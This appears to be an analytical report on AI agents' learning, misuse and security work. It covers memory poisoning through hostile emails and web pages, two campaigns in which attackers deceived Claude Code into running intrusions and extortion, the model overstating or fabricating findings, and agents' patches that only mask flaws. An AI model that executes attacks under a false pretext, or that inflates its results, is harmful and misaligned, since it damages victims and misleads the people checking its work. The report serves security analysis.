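*Continual Learning Exam* uses longer and more realistic work, with 120 tasks that each consist of five assignments in one job. In one task, an agent reviews fixes to an old chip design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks their security and writes notices for customers. It must pass each assignment to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the assignments with one submission each. When it could see which broad category of requirements it had failed and submit once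 more, it passed 47.7% and completed all five assignments in 28 tasks. Across 17 combinations of model and harness, feedback and a second try added a median of 5.3 points.

These scores are strict because assignments have about 27 criteria on average, and work that misses even one fails. The automatic grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual criteria, but one mistaken "fail" is enough to fail correct work. The test did not include newer models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

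More importantly, nobody ran the same agents with their memories wiped between tasks, although the paper recommends this comparison. The scores therefore show how well agents handle long professional jobs, but not how much experience helped them. The harness clearly matters, since six models with two submissions averaged 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better memory could explain the gap, but so could any other difference between the harnesses.

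### Lessons that are wrong, stale or planted

Asawa and colleagues describe a common failure in which agents formed a wrong belief about the database early on and kept it even when feedback showed that their answers were incorrect. Stored memories also contained rules drawn from too few cases and facts that were no longer true after the tables changed.

A saved note can make this worse, because it usually contains the conclusion without the evidence. It can also stop the agent from collecting evidence against that conclusion. For example, if a security agent records that a certain alert is always harmless, it may stop investigating the alerts that would prove the note wrong.

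Schneider reports that researchers doubt whether models can catch such errors well by reviewing their own work when a simple prompt asks them to reflect and they get no new information from outside. Some apparent successes relied on feedback from a compiler, or on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. The Rust experiment is consistent with this doubt, since reflection without tests made GPT-4 perform worse. Voyager's checker was just another GPT-4 call, but it received the state of the game, so if the task was to make a shovel, it could check whether there was one.

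Stored notes also create a security problem. Lazer and colleagues list memory poisoning, the corruption of an agent's memory by hostile input, among the systemic risks of agents. Many agents read emails and web pages written by strangers. If misleading text from these sources ends up in a saved note, it can affect later sessions in which the agent doesn't see the original and may mistake the note for its own earlier conclusion. The risk is greatest for files that the agent loads in every session.

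One advantage of storing notes in files is that people can read them. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes external memory as a layer that people can inspect and update, unlike the model's weights. An optional OpenClaw component stores claims with their evidence and tracks contradictions and out-of-date entries. This should make bad notes easier to find if someone checks them.

### Why the parameters stay fixed

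Lessons trained into the model itself would take up no context, but the main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, researchers found that training a neural network on one task and then on another could overwrite what it had learned from the first. This happens because the same parameters serve many purposes, so a change that helps with one can damage others.

Developers can partly remedy this by mixing old examples into the new training, limiting changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks, or freezing the model and training a small set of additional parameters. Companies normally update a model's parameters by training and testing a new version before they release it. Schneider considers continual change during use an open challenge, and says lifelong learning in agents mostly means changing their instructions. Asawa and colleagues tested no methods that change parameters,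 so their results can't show whether such methods would do better than notes.

### Does an agent with a fixed model learn?

Anthropic (2026) says that memory and dreaming turn its Claude agents into "self-learning systems". One objection is that the model itself hasn't changed, so an agent whose memory files are deleted is back where it started. On this view, calling the process learning is like saying that a person has learned a phone number by writing it down.

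Voyager supports part of this objection. AutoGPT had failed every task in the new world, but it completed some of them with Voyager's library of programs, although it had none of the experience that produced them. Voyager's gains were in the files, where another agent could use them.

But the objection is about the model, and it is the whole agent that acts. Voyager wrote its own manual from its successes and failures, and this manual let it do unfamiliar tasks in fewer rounds. That counts as learning by Russell and Norvig's standard, which is how far a system's own experience determines its behaviour. So it is reasonable to say that an agent has learned if it does better on new tasks with its stored experience than without it, as Voyager did. Reflexion's ALFWorld result is weaker evidence because the agent repeated the same tasks. An assistant that merely recalls a user's birthday hasn't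 shown that it can do anything better.

The model still limits what an agent can learn this way, as the results with starchat-beta and GPT-3.5 suggest. One agent's lessons, including its mistakes, can be copied to a thousand others in seconds. Since an agent's notes affect what it does, a safety test of a newly installed agent may be a poor guide to how it behaves after six months of use.

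## An espionage campaign run through a coding agent, September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that attackers were using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' systems. The agent ran in the same kind of loop that programmers use to fix failing tests and kept notes from one session to the next. Anthropic described the case two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), where it named the attackers GTG-1002.

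The group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims or say exactly how many there were. If a handful means about five, roughly one attempt in six succeeded. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* begins by stating that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but about 30 is the number it targeted.

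### Detection and the case against China

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, testified about the case to Congress in December 2025. According to the hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), one of Anthropic's automated detection systems triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some of the accounts may therefore have been active for more than three weeks.

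Anthropic has "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. It did not explain why in its November report, as The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* pointed out. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state operations, and that its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. He said the operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

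Office hours are weak evidence because they fit anyone in the same time zone and are easy to fake. The overlap with earlier operations would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published the details. China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus", but it relies on Anthropic's account.

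### What the model did and what people decided

Before the first attack, the human operators built software around Claude Code that acted as a second harness. Claude split each attack into tasks for other instances of Claude, while the software recorded progress and controlled when the attack moved to the next stage. The operators also lied to the model about who they were and what the work was for.

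| Stage | What the model did | What people decided | Main capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack | – |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once and listed possible weak points | Whether to go on to an attack | Splitting a goal into tasks |
| Initial access | Looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and tested them | Whether to use an exploit to break in | Acting on results |
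| Lateral movement | Collected login details and found out which systems they opened | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems | Acting on results |
| Data collection | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep | Splitting a goal and acting on results |
| Records and handover | Documented the attack throughout | What to do next with the access | Keeping state across sessions |

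An operator could start with little more than the name of an organisation. Planning turned this into an ordered set of smaller jobs, which let several instances of Claude work at the same time. Each target had its own context, which kept findings about different companies separate.

The next stages depended on feedback. In one sequence described by Anthropic, Claude listed a target's services, found a flaw, wrote an exploit and confirmed that it worked. After the operator approved, Claude broke in and began exploring the system. Claude Code could test the exploit, read the response and revise its next step, while a chatbot could have suggested that the flaw was probably exploitable. This sequence took Claude 1 to 4 hours and the operator 2 to 10 minutes. A second sequence, in which Claude searched a database and sorted what it found, took Claude 2 to 6 hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes.

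Claude also recorded what it had found, taken and tried in ordinary text files, which served the same purpose as a coding agent's project notes. With these files, Claude could resume a campaign after a break without a person reconstructing the earlier work, and one operator could take over from another. Anthropic found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted.

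People kept control of the steps that were hardest to reverse, which made them approvers on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale. An approver permits or refuses an agent's risky steps.

### What "80 to 90%" measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work of the intrusions, based on the pace of the activity and the volume and patterns of requests. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the figure is the share of tasks Claude automated, and that in the rest the operators reviewed its output or directed it.

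A shorter summary by Anthropic gives the same percentage as a share of "the campaign", which is too broad. The percentage excludes the software that people built beforehand, which Klein called the hardest part of the system, and it gives a decision about whether to break into a government agency no more weight than a routine scan. Anthropic estimates in the summary that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, each of which could have stopped an attack.

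The figure also doesn't show how much of the automation was due to AI. The group relied mostly on freely available security tools, some of which, such as network scanners, were already automated. When Claude used one of these, its contribution was to choose the tool and interpret the output. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done.

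The human share of the work is quite different when measured in other ways. In the two sequences above, Claude worked for three to ten hours in total and the operator for 7 to 30 minutes. If the shorter times belong together, and the longer times do too, the operator accounted for only 4 to 5% of the combined time. Including the weeks or months that people may have spent on the software would raise the human share a lot, perhaps above half.

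Klein and Graham both compared the model's work to that of a team of about ten people. This comparison may restate the estimate rather than independently support it, because ten workers under one manager make up 91% of a group of eleven.

### Findings the operators had to check

Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed to have found, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

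Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. A false password fails as soon as someone tries it, so an agent with good feedback could discard it without help. Labeling a public document a secret causes no such failure, so someone who knows the subject has to notice the mistake. By then, it may have affected which systems the agent searched next.

Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that such errors may explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded. The errors probably contributed, but large companies and government agencies are also hard for human attackers to breach. Anthropic did not publish how often the model was wrong or why individual attacks failed.

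### The extortion campaign of August 2025

A few months earlier, in a case Anthropic named GTG-2002, a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, says the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals and other healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

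Claude Code searched thousands of remote-access systems for weak points and helped with the intrusions as they happened. It worked on malware, extracted data and sorted the stolen records. It then analysed victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts and wrote a tailored ransom note for each victim. The demands mostly ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. A file of standing instructions, loaded in every session, set out the criminal's preferred methods. Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this kind of activity and shared technical evidence with partners.

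In November, Anthropic described the espionage campaign as an escalation because people in the extortion case had been "very much still in the loop". Its earlier descriptions of the extortion case had put more emphasis on the model's independence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) says the criminal let Claude make tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. In an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, Klein went further and said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

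Both accounts can be right if they describe different kinds of autonomy, which a single percentage can't distinguish. The extortionist directed the work closely but let Claude influence some of the biggest decisions, such as the size of a ransom. The espionage group had people make the main decisions but let the model work alone for hours between them.

### From advice to execution

Klein told CyberScoop that in March 2025, malicious users were still copying text back and forth between a chatbot and their own tools to build malware or phishing messages. The August report describes a similar case. Someone who apparently couldn't write working ransomware alone developed it with Claude and sold it for $400 to $1,200. Claude helped create the ransomware, but other criminals had to use it.

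When a model only advises, a person has to carry out each suggestion and report the result. The attack can go no faster than that person, who also needs enough skill to follow the advice. When the model executes the steps itself, the person mainly approves and checks its work. An operator who spends ten minutes on a job that takes the agent four hours can oversee several targets at once. At its busiest, GTG-1002's operation made thousands of requests, often several per second.

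Errors are also more serious when an agent carries out actions itself instead of only advising. A person can ignore bad advice, but a bad action may set off an alarm on the victim's network before anyone has reviewed it.

However, an agent that carries out an attack leaves the model's developer with more evidence than a user's questions about hacking do. Such questions may come from a student, but a long series of tool calls against a real company's systems is harder to explain. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the GTG-1002 attack eventually triggered detection. An attacker who ran an open-weight model privately would leave no such record with a developer, although the victims could still notice the intrusion.

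### Doubts about the evidence

The most common complaint was that nobody could check Anthropic's account. Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, so that other organisations can search their networks for the same group. Anthropic published none, and Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts Anthropic's report with an October 2025 report by the security firm Volexity, which gave technical details of a suspected Chinese group that used language models.

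Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham testified that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This partly answers the complaint about usefulness, because the recipients could look for the group. But it doesn't help organisations outside the arrangement or let independent researchers test the claims about autonomy.

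Anthropic's first public summary also contained a significant mistake. It gave the peak speed as "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. No human could type at either speed, but the first is hundreds of times higher.

Others doubted that the attack was new. Beaumont said its techniques were all off-the-shelf and that ways to detect them already existed. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had built a similar framework that automated large parts of a ransomware attack. Graham conceded in his testimony that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. The company based its claim of novelty on how much of a real operation the model had carried out.

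Academics quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* disagreed about whether that was enough. Mike Wilkes of Columbia University and NYU called the attacks trivial but found their largely self-driven orchestration alarming. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen described the operation as "a hybrid model" under human direction, and thought existing frameworks and scripts could have been similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought many of the details were plausible but the autonomy was probably overstated.

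Mitrokotsa's comparison is reasonable for scanning and testing passwords. It is less convincing for reading an unfamiliar company's databases and judging which records matter, because a script's author must know in advance what to look for.

*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* also cites the small number of successes as a reason to doubt that the capability was newly dangerous. But an attacker who can try 30 targets with little effort doesn't need a high success rate, because a few intrusions into the right organisations could make an espionage campaign worthwhile.

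Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to scare people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic does have an interest in making its models look powerful, though the report also showed that attackers had misused its product to break into real organisations. Meta had its own interest in the future of open models.

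Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American service, and wondered whether the group wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code worked better than the alternatives, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell which is right.

The evidence is good enough to believe that a group used a coding agent for most stages of real intrusions. Graham gave the same account under oath, and coding agents could already do each of the steps. The evidence is much weaker on exactly how much of the work the agent did and on who was responsible.

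### What Anthropic has seen since

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, before the sharper rise in attacks that autumn. The report appeared on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic reports that the method it documented in November 2025 had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Publicly available frameworks reproduced much of the difficult part, so attackers no longer had to build it themselves.

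A suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected to Ukraine. It had agents check whether security products had detected its malware and rework the malware if they had. This is a form of adaptation in which the attacker uses the defender's detections as feedback. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations, and its agents kept looking for unknown vulnerabilities while the operators were away. One French-speaking activist tracked 42 targets, mostly connected to European politics, and got into at least 14 of them.

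The activist's success rate, about one in three, looks higher than GTG-1002's, but the two had different targets and Anthropic may have counted their successes differently. In one intrusion, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

The new report answers some of the earlier criticism. It includes indicators of compromise for several cases, and Microsoft had independently described one of the Russian group's methods in July 2026. But Anthropic chose the most notable cases and can see only the misuse of its own models, so the cases don't show how common such attacks are. All the cyber operations used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found none that used its more capable Fable or Mythos models.

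Anthropic still describes the attacks as familiar, relying on methods such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment, although some of the attackers found previously unknown flaws. In its view, the main change is that work that used to require a skilled team now costs much less, which makes smaller organisations worth attacking.

The operations varied widely in how much they left to the model. In some, Claude only helped to write malware, while in others groups of agents attacked several victims at once for hours or days. People still chose targets, reviewed results and decided how to make money from them, unlike in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which had no human attacker. More autonomy did not always mean more damage, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

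## Finding and repairing software flaws: the AI Cyber Challenge and Project Glasswing

The attackers in those campaigns mostly relied on familiar methods. Agents can also search for flaws that nobody has reported, and attackers and defenders search in the same way. Both read the code or run the program on unusual inputs, guess where it might go wrong, and look for an input that confirms the guess. Attackers need that input to build an exploit, and defenders need it to reproduce and repair the fault. If both work on a downloaded copy of open-source code, their agents' logs could look identical until someone decides to exploit or patch the flaw.

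### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government health research agency. The contest tested whether software could both find and repair flaws without help. An earlier DARPA contest had used simplified programs in a controlled testbed, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper on its system. The new one used real open-source software of the kind hospitals and utilities depend on. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, where the rules banned human help, as the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), explains.

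Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the final in detail in *SoK*, though many of them belonged to the winning team. The systems worked for about 143 hours on 48 scored challenges from 24 programs. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most written by hand so that a language model couldn't recall the answer from its training data. Some challenges covered a whole program and others only a recent change to it. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

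| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on a warning from a conventional code scanner | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report that links everything belonging to one flaw | −7 to 7 |

In the first three rows, an immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. The organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs from all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only one way of reaching the flaw could fail.

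Wrong submissions also lowered the score. If r is the share of a team's submissions on a challenge that were right, the penalties that Zhang and colleagues report fit a multiplier of

1 − (1 − r)⁴

A team lost almost none of its score if it was right 90% of the time, 6% if it was right 50% of the time, and 13% if it was right 40% of the time. The rule allowed some guessing, but it still moved Theori, a team from the US and South Korea, from second place to third.

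### What the teams found and repaired

The table shows the combined results of all the teams. The semifinal results are from DARPA (2024), and the final results are from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
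| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA's announcement describes it as a share of the flaws that the teams identified. In the final, the teams patched 80% of the flaws they found, compared with 68% in the semifinal. Most of the improvement was therefore in finding flaws, although the two rounds used different programs and somewhat different rules.

No single system matched these totals. Team Atlanta, a group from three universities and Samsung Research, won the $4 million first prize. Its system submitted 43 valid triggering inputs and 31 correct patches.

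The real flaws were those nobody had planted. The one from the semifinal was in SQLite3, a widely used database program. After the final, Zhang and colleagues raised the count from 18 to 25, across 10 projects, and found that the teams had patched 12 of them, a lower share than for the planted flaws.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison makes repair look cheaper than it was. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successful submissions. Zhang and colleagues counted only 590 submissions, both correct and incorrect, after removing duplicates. One team had sent more than 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same flaw, so DARPA's average probably includes duplicates.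 Team Atlanta spent about $103,000, or $3,300 for each correct patch, including the cost of finding the flaw. Neither average covers the two years that engineers spent building the systems.

### Models alongside older tools

All seven teams used fuzzing, a method that predates language models. A fuzzer runs a program on a huge number of automatically altered inputs and checks for crashes. This doesn't require understanding the code, and a crash is clear evidence that something is wrong.

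Five teams also used models to look for flaws directly. The models read the code, picked out suspicious places and wrote inputs to test them. The fuzzer then altered the inputs that had failed to trigger a flaw, and in some systems its record of which code it had reached helped the models choose what to try next.

To see what the models added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in programs written in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The competing systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed. Models helped most when a challenge pointed to a recent code change, or when an input had to follow a complicated format, such as a spreadsheet's.

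The three leading systems used models quite differently. Team Atlanta ran several independent search methods in parallel and had eight patching agents. Trail of Bits divided the work into fixed steps and used mid-priced models only where conventional tools fell short. Theori gave its models the most freedom to direct the work.

The ranking is weak evidence of which design was best, because much of the difference between teams came from systems breaking down. The Trail of Bits and Theori systems stopped scoring partway through, probably after a program whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic methods could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

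Simpler designs may now be enough for much of the patching. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared fixed workflows, single agents, groups of agents and general-purpose coding agents on real vulnerabilities, and the general-purpose agents produced the best patches overall. This fits broader evidence from software repair that strong models need less elaborate harnesses.

### Why a patch needs its own test

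One input is enough to prove that a flaw exists, but a repair has to work for every input. Write P(x) for what the original program does with input x, and P′(x) for what the patched program does. Then:

- The program has a flaw if P(x) is unsafe for at least one x.
- The patch is correct if P′(x) is safe for every x, and P′(x) = P(x) wherever the original behaved correctly.

Automatic checks can cover only a small sample of a program's possible inputs. In the competition, the usual checks were whether the patched program could be built, ran without failing on the input that had triggered the flaw, and passed the project's existing tests.

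Zhang and colleagues measured how much such checks miss by running Claude Code on the 63 planted flaws. It produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 of them. Experts then reviewed these patches by hand and judged 20 to be wrong, which lowered the success rate from 84% to 52%. A simpler patching agent did slightly worse, with 26 of its 57 passing patches wrong.

Some of the wrong patches only hid the symptom. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, an agent might add a fixed limit on the number of rounds without removing the cause. Other patches repaired one route to the flaw but missed another, or changed what the program normally did. One patch made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Reflexion's agents had a similar problem when they stopped working on wrong programs that passed the agents' own tests. The consequences can be worse with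 security patches, because a maintainer who accepts the patch may close the report while the flaw remains.

More checking seems to make patches more accurate. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79% of Trail of Bits' were correct. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, and all 11 of its patches were correct, though it may have attempted easier cases. The more accurate teams tested patches against several inputs that triggered the flaw, fuzzed the patched program or had a model review the change.

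Newer models still make these mistakes. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities. Few patches closed every known route of attack without changing the program's behaviour. The researchers conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to alter a program, or to add or hide flaws, than to fix known ones. That conclusion is too broad, because the study covered only six flaws, chosen for their complexity, and some prompts deliberately gave the models incomplete or incorrect information. The study is better evidence that skilled people still need to review difficult patches.

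### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company considered too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic attributed the model's security skills to its strength in coding and reasoning. In the preceding weeks it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

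The model could also write exploits, and Anthropic says it found nearly all of the flaws and developed many of the exploits without human direction. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, so it gave defenders access first. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic began with these organisations because one repair in software that billions of people use can protect all of them. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the company expanded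 the programme in June, and in October it moved the members into a broader system of access tiers for security professionals.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 2026 reported that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks. The two searches may have differed in length and cost, so the large gap between their results isn't a precise measure of how much the model had improved.

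Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical in severity. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% deserved a high or critical rating, so the model was better at identifying real flaws than at judging their severity.

### How many flaws maintainers fixed

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks its findings in open-source software from discovery to repair. The counts below are from November 2, 2026, and cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

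| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a check | 1,862 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic, possibly with false alarms | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Poireault (2026) gives a much lower number of repairs in the Infosecurity Magazine article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, which reports that Anthropic's public ledger had 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. These add up to 5,083, almost the same as the 5,087 reports on the dashboard, so the two sources differ mainly on how many flaws maintainers repaired.

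Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The 217 are the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. The larger number is the better estimate of repairs, but it is only 12% of the flaws reported. Neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and patched in their own products.

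Poireault's figures come from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity points out that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. But the dashboard's wider count rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 that an earlier VulnCheck post gave for September. Repairs were continuing, but very slowly compared with discovery. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need more than three years to work through the other 4,458 reports if all of them were real.

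Garrity also notes that Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding of the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates are therefore evidence that the models kept finding the same flaws, and that the 37,966 candidates probably contain far fewer distinct ones. Garrity instead takes the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, which does not fit Anthropic's definition.

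Separate evidence suggests that different searchers find the same flaws. In another post, VulnCheck identified several flaws that appeared to have a patch before Anthropic reported them, including one in the encryption software OpenSSL that another security firm had found. If two defenders can find a flaw independently, an attacker may find it too, which makes a long wait for a patch more dangerous.

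VulnCheck doubts that the danger is as great as Anthropic suggested, because attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it could credit to Anthropic. The low number is reassuring, but it can't show that the flaws were harmless. Private reporting is meant to get flaws patched before attackers can use them, so few would be exploited if the programme worked, even if the flaws were dangerous. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen points out, and Anthropic sells the models, so both have a commercial interest in how people read these figures.

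### Between the report and the repair

After a model produces a candidate, people normally have to take it through several more steps:

1. A reviewer reproduces the fault and decides whether it is a security problem.
2. The reviewer checks whether a fix already exists, judges the severity and writes a private report.
3. The maintainer repeats much of this check, finds the cause and writes a patch.
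4. The maintainer tests the patch and releases a new version.
5. Everyone who uses the software installs it.

The first steps already cause a backlog. By November, outside firms had judged 6,009 findings real, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after such a check. Some of the rest may have been duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says it and its partners have confirmed many flaws they haven't had the capacity to report.

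Reports then wait for maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with many poor AI-generated reports from other sources. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic includes a candidate patch when its tools produce one and offers to help improve it. This can save time, but the maintainer still has to check the patch.

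Sending findings without a human check leaves the maintainer to do that check. By November, Anthropic had sent 63% of its reports this way, many of them because maintainers had asked for every finding. The dashboard's 94.2% accuracy rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, so it excludes these reports. A real flaw counts as correct even if it is a duplicate or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it.

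The data-transfer program curl shows how much work unchecked reports can create. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 assessed or published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor vulnerabilities and nine were still waiting for a verdict. Curl is unusually well tested, so other maintainers may get more useful results. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of the number of reports it receives.

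Repair goes faster when an organisation owns the code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to companies, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They could assign their own staff and didn't need to convince anyone outside the organisation that a flaw was real. Anthropic gave no figure for how many of those patches proved incomplete, and wrong patches often pass automatic tests.

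Even a good patch protects only the machines it is installed on. Programmers normally keep the details of a flaw private for 90 days after discovery, or for about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner, so that users have time to update. Once the details are public, attackers can use them against anyone who hasn't updated.

### Microsoft's monthly patches

Microsoft, a Glasswing partner with its own engineers and update system, has repaired far more flaws than the open-source projects on Anthropic's dashboard. It releases most of its security patches on one day each month. Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counted 570 fixes in July, 400 in August and a record 974 in September. Other counts differ somewhat. For example, The Stack gives more than 630 for July.

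Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). That was more than in any full year before 2026, and Microsoft credited language models for the volume. The Stack also links the surge to the security models that Anthropic and OpenAI released earlier in the year.

These numbers show that a large company can patch newly discovered flaws quickly, but not how many flaws remain. A rising count could mean that Microsoft is catching up or that models keep finding more. More patches also mean more work for customers. A hospital that tests each update on its own equipment before installing it must test many more changes in the same month or leave known flaws unpatched for longer.

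### HAWK: a weakness found before deployment

Finding a flaw helps most before anyone depends on the flawed system. HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which let a computer verify who sent a message or published a program. Its designers had proposed it as a US standard that would remain secure against future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. This took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the work of an attack, so reducing a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would cut the number of steps an attacker needs by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

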